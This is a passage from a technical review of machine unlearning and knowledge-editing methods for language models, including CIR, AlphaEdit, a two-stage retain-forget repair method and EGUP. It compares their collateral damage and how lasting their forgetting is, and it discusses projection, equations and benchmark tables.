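The researchers stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither of the other methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the loss rise by 3% for those methods. After a relearning test, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best competitor for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. The ratios are large mainly because almost none of the competitors' forgetting lasted. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best competitor's lasting reduction in biology was at most 1.25 points.

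Training on retained text also helped CIR. Without this training, accuracy after relearning was 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity, compared with about 25% from guessing. Some of the accuracy above 25% may come from picking the longest option rather than from knowledge, since the longest option was correct for 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy.

A tuning experiment shows how much the projection contributed to CIR's results, which the main comparison can't show because CIR also has a different loss from its competitors. The table gives accuracy in this experiment on the cybersecurity questions after relearning, with an allowed disruption of 0.5% and no training on retained text.

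| Layers targeted | Circuit Breakers loss | Same loss, with projection | CIR's loss, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% | 37.4% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.2% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

The projection, which removes common directions, helped in every layer range, by 6.4 points on average. The new loss added another 6.6 points, so the projection accounted for about half of the improvement. Its effect was twice as large in layers 6 to 12, but the researchers chose those layers using these same results.

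This is the best evidence among these methods that removing the shared part of an update helps. The benefit is unlikely to come from a smaller update, because training scales every unlearning update to a fixed size.

### Forgetting that lasted

In another 50 runs, Sondej and Yang recorded how much each model had forgotten when its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting before that point lasted through a relearning test, while later forgetting could usually be reversed. Allowing CIR to cause 1% disruption instead of 0.1% likewise added little lasting forgetting.

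Their explanation is that disruptive unlearning breaks general representations, and almost any later training in the same field repairs them and brings back the facts that depended on them. This could also explain why Ko and colleagues were able to restore harmful responses by training a model on harmless answers.

The 0.1% limit is less certain than the pattern. The researchers found it by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so other models and subjects may need a different limit. An average can also hide concentrated damage. The average loss would rise by 0.1% if the loss doubled on one word in a thousand and stayed the same on the rest, and those words could all be about vaccines.

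### Null-space projection

CIR infers what to protect from what is common. AlphaEdit starts from a sample of facts to preserve. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the keys lies along it. Keeping only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, as the columns of $\hat U$, gives the projection

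$$P=\hat U\hat U^\top,\qquad \Delta P K_0\approx 0$$

Any update $\Delta$ multiplied by $P$ leaves the layer's output for the sampled facts almost unchanged. The edit itself is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}}=RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the facts to change, $R$ the changes wanted for them and $K_p$ the keys from earlier edits. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

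If $\Delta PK_0$ were exactly zero, those 100,000 facts would be fully protected. But a key in Llama 3 8B has only about 14,000 entries, so the keys in a sample this large have components in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a finite sample also makes the projection approximate, and cites work on how the leakage accumulates over successive edits.

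The table shows results after 2,000 edits. The neighbour scores come from Meng and colleagues' test of facts that have the same answer an edited fact had before the edit.

| Model | New answers preferred: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Neighbours: before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 98.6% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
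| GPT-2 XL | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better throughout, but it still lost almost 22 points on the neighbours in Llama 3. Like the matrix $C$ in ROME, a general sample gives no special protection to the facts closest to an edit.

Besides adding the projection, AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty on changes to old facts with a plain penalty on the update's size. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately in *FisherEdit*. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so the projection left nearly every update unchanged. Removing the projection without changing the size penalty made almost no difference to edited or neighbouring facts in most of the settings tested, while changing the size penalty made a large difference. However, Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection to three existing editors improved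 their editing scores by 28% on average, so it may matter more in other methods.

The size penalty probably prevents a general breakdown instead of protecting particular neighbours. In AlphaEdit, a weak penalty made the updates unstable, and even the edits themselves failed. This would explain why the penalty worked so well even though Kaplan and colleagues found that restricting weight changes was a poor way to protect old facts.

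Yang and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions. This preserved neighbouring facts better, but the edits succeeded less often and generalised less well to paraphrases. Some of the directions removed to protect other facts are also ones that the edit needs, which is the trade-off in the two-dimensional example. This result is better evidence about sharing than AlphaEdit's headline scores. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly notes that the projection weakens an edit most when its key lies largely along directions that existing keys occupy.

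Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to $F$, the average squared gradient of the loss for that weight on a sample of exam questions. In Llama 3 it raised the neighbour score from 73.3% to 75.7%, while edit success stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that protection should act on individual weights rather than whole directions, whereas Sondej and Yang found that filtering individual weights still allowed damage. These results are compatible because weights that matter for many exam questions are easy to identify, while the weights at risk for Italy's capital poorly predict those at risk for Spain's.

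Projection does not require finding the weights that hold a fact, which is consistent with AlphaEdit's chance-level localization score in LACUNA. But it depends on how the rest of the network uses the layer's output. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, but Gemma-2 2B ranked the new answer above the old one only 45% of the time. They suspect the cause is a normalization step after the MLP, which rescales what the edit adds.

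They also continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models tested preferred the new answers only about half the time, perhaps because the edits had used up the free directions. But GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain that way, and the researchers leave open whether the recovery was real. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, which is clearer evidence that the protection has limits.

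### Repairing the neighbours afterwards

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* uses projection in the opposite order. It first makes a model forget, which damages the adjacent set, and then repairs that damage without restoring what the model forgot. In the main experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier to sort photographs into 20 broad categories and then made it forget aquarium fish. Four other kinds of fish formed the adjacent set, and everything else formed the remote set.

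The first stage raises the forget loss $L_f$ while holding the remote loss $L_{\text{rem}}$ at its original value $L^0_{\text{rem}}$, by minimizing

$$-L_f+\lambda\,(L_{\text{rem}}-L^0_{\text{rem}})+\frac{\mu}{2}(L_{\text{rem}}-L^0_{\text{rem}})^2$$

After each step, $\lambda$ rises if the remote loss is too high and falls if it is too low, so nobody has to choose the balance in advance. This stage leaves out the adjacent images because their gradient conflicts with forgetting.

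The second stage trains on the adjacent images, but first removes from their gradient any component that would change the average forget or remote loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{adj}}-\text{Proj}_V\nabla L_{\text{adj}}\big),\qquad V=\text{span}\{\nabla L_f,\nabla L_{\text{rem}}\}$$

This projection failed on its own. The average forget loss stayed level, but the model began to recognize aquarium fish again. Suppose two forgotten photographs both have a loss of 5. Training on other fish might lower one to 0.1 and raise the other to 9.9. The average is still 5, but the model now classifies the first photograph correctly.

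To prevent this, the researchers constrain the whole distribution of losses. They compare the current losses with those at the end of the first stage using the Wasserstein distance, which Wybitul and colleagues applied to activations. The squared gaps average 24 in the example. They replace $L_f$ in the projection with an equal mixture of the average loss and this measure. The table shows accuracy on new images. GDR also adjusts gradients to reduce conflict between forgetting and retention.

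| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Further training on retained images | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| GDR | 8.7% | 22.3% | 79.9% |
| Two-stage method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

Without the constraint on the spread, accuracy was 14.3% on aquarium fish and 87.0% on the other fish. Keeping the aquarium fish forgotten therefore lowered accuracy on the other fish by about nine points. This is a sign of entanglement, because part of what improved recognition of the other fish also restored recognition of the aquarium fish.

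The good score on other fish comes partly from training directly on those four kinds. A fifth kind that was in neither retained set would not have this protection. GDR's low score also shows that adjusting gradients is not enough by itself.

The second stage has no update to make when the adjacent gradient lies entirely within $V$, just as no update remains for two facts with the same key. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only for small steps. The method also has more difficulty when the sets are more alike. In a harder test with photographs of celebrities, the forgotten and adjacent faces belonged to the same class and differed only in apparent age or glasses. The method reduced accuracy on new forgotten faces from 81.4% to 25.5%, but accuracy on the adjacent ones also fell, from 89.9% to 75.1%. The researchers tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether the repair would work for a model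 that writes text.

### Adjusting the strength of forgetting

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, vary how strongly a model unlearns each example. Their method, EGUP, represents each forget example by a vector and computes its cosine similarity $s_i$ to the average vector of the retained data. The example's weight in the forget loss is

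$$w_i=\frac{\exp(k\,e^{-s_i})}{\sum_j\exp(k\,e^{-s_j})}$$

Examples more similar to the retained data get less weight. With $k=10$, two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 get 12% and 88% of the weight. The reasoning is that a model retrained without an example would still do well on it if the retained data contained similar examples. The paper's abstract describes more forgetting for closer examples, but in both the algorithm and the detailed explanation, they get less weight.

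EGUP also limits how far forgetting should go. Another language model guesses how a model that had never seen the forget data would answer. For example, it guessed that an invented author of French literature wrote science fiction. EGUP applies a penalty when the loss on the true answer exceeds the loss on this guess. The written algorithm reverses this condition too, so it is unclear which version produced the results. A third term regulates how quickly each example's vector changes during training.

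Tests of EGUP used invented authors and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one using a p-value. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. When the task was to make Llama 2 7B forget 5% of the authors, adding EGUP to NPO with retained data raised the p-value from 0.00008 to 0.96 and general usefulness from 0.59 to 0.62. With plain gradient ascent, the p-value stayed at about 0.00001.

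Results on real text were mixed. With the same combination, the score for retained knowledge rose from 37.5 to 46.5 on news articles but fell from 43.9 to 38.8 on the Harry Potter books. With GradDiff on news articles, the score fell from 22.4 to zero.

EGUP is a weak test of the sharing account because weighting an example changes the length of its update but not its direction. Liu and colleagues also tested EGUP's parts separately. Without the limit on forgetting, the entanglement-guided part brought the forget loss closer to a retrained model's but raised the loss on retained data. The reduction in collateral damage came from the limit, which does not measure entanglement.

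Comparing each example with a single average should also fail when the retained data are diverse. If two retained facts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average points halfway between them. A forget example at (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.71 to that average, although it coincides with a retained fact. The method might also fail to remove a dangerous fact that resembles ordinary medicine, because that fact would get a low weight.

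### Shared facts or shared ways of answering

The projection results fit the idea that sharing causes collateral damage, but they are weaker evidence of what the model shares. The directions that CIR removes are common to many texts, so they probably represent general features, such as the meaning of "capital" or the fact that an answer comes next. Removing them would protect the model's knowledge of Spain's capital even if it stored every country's capital in separate weights, as long as it used the same mechanism to answer all such questions.

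Peleg and colleagues' results suggest this kind of sharing, because unlearning the Challenger disaster damaged answers to unrelated questions of the same form. CIR should work well against such damage, but less well when two facts overlap in something rare and specific, which is also where AlphaEdit's general sample gives the least protection. Comparing the damage to recall of Spain's capital with the damage to recall of France's largest city, with and without the projection, would help show which kind of sharing CIR removes.
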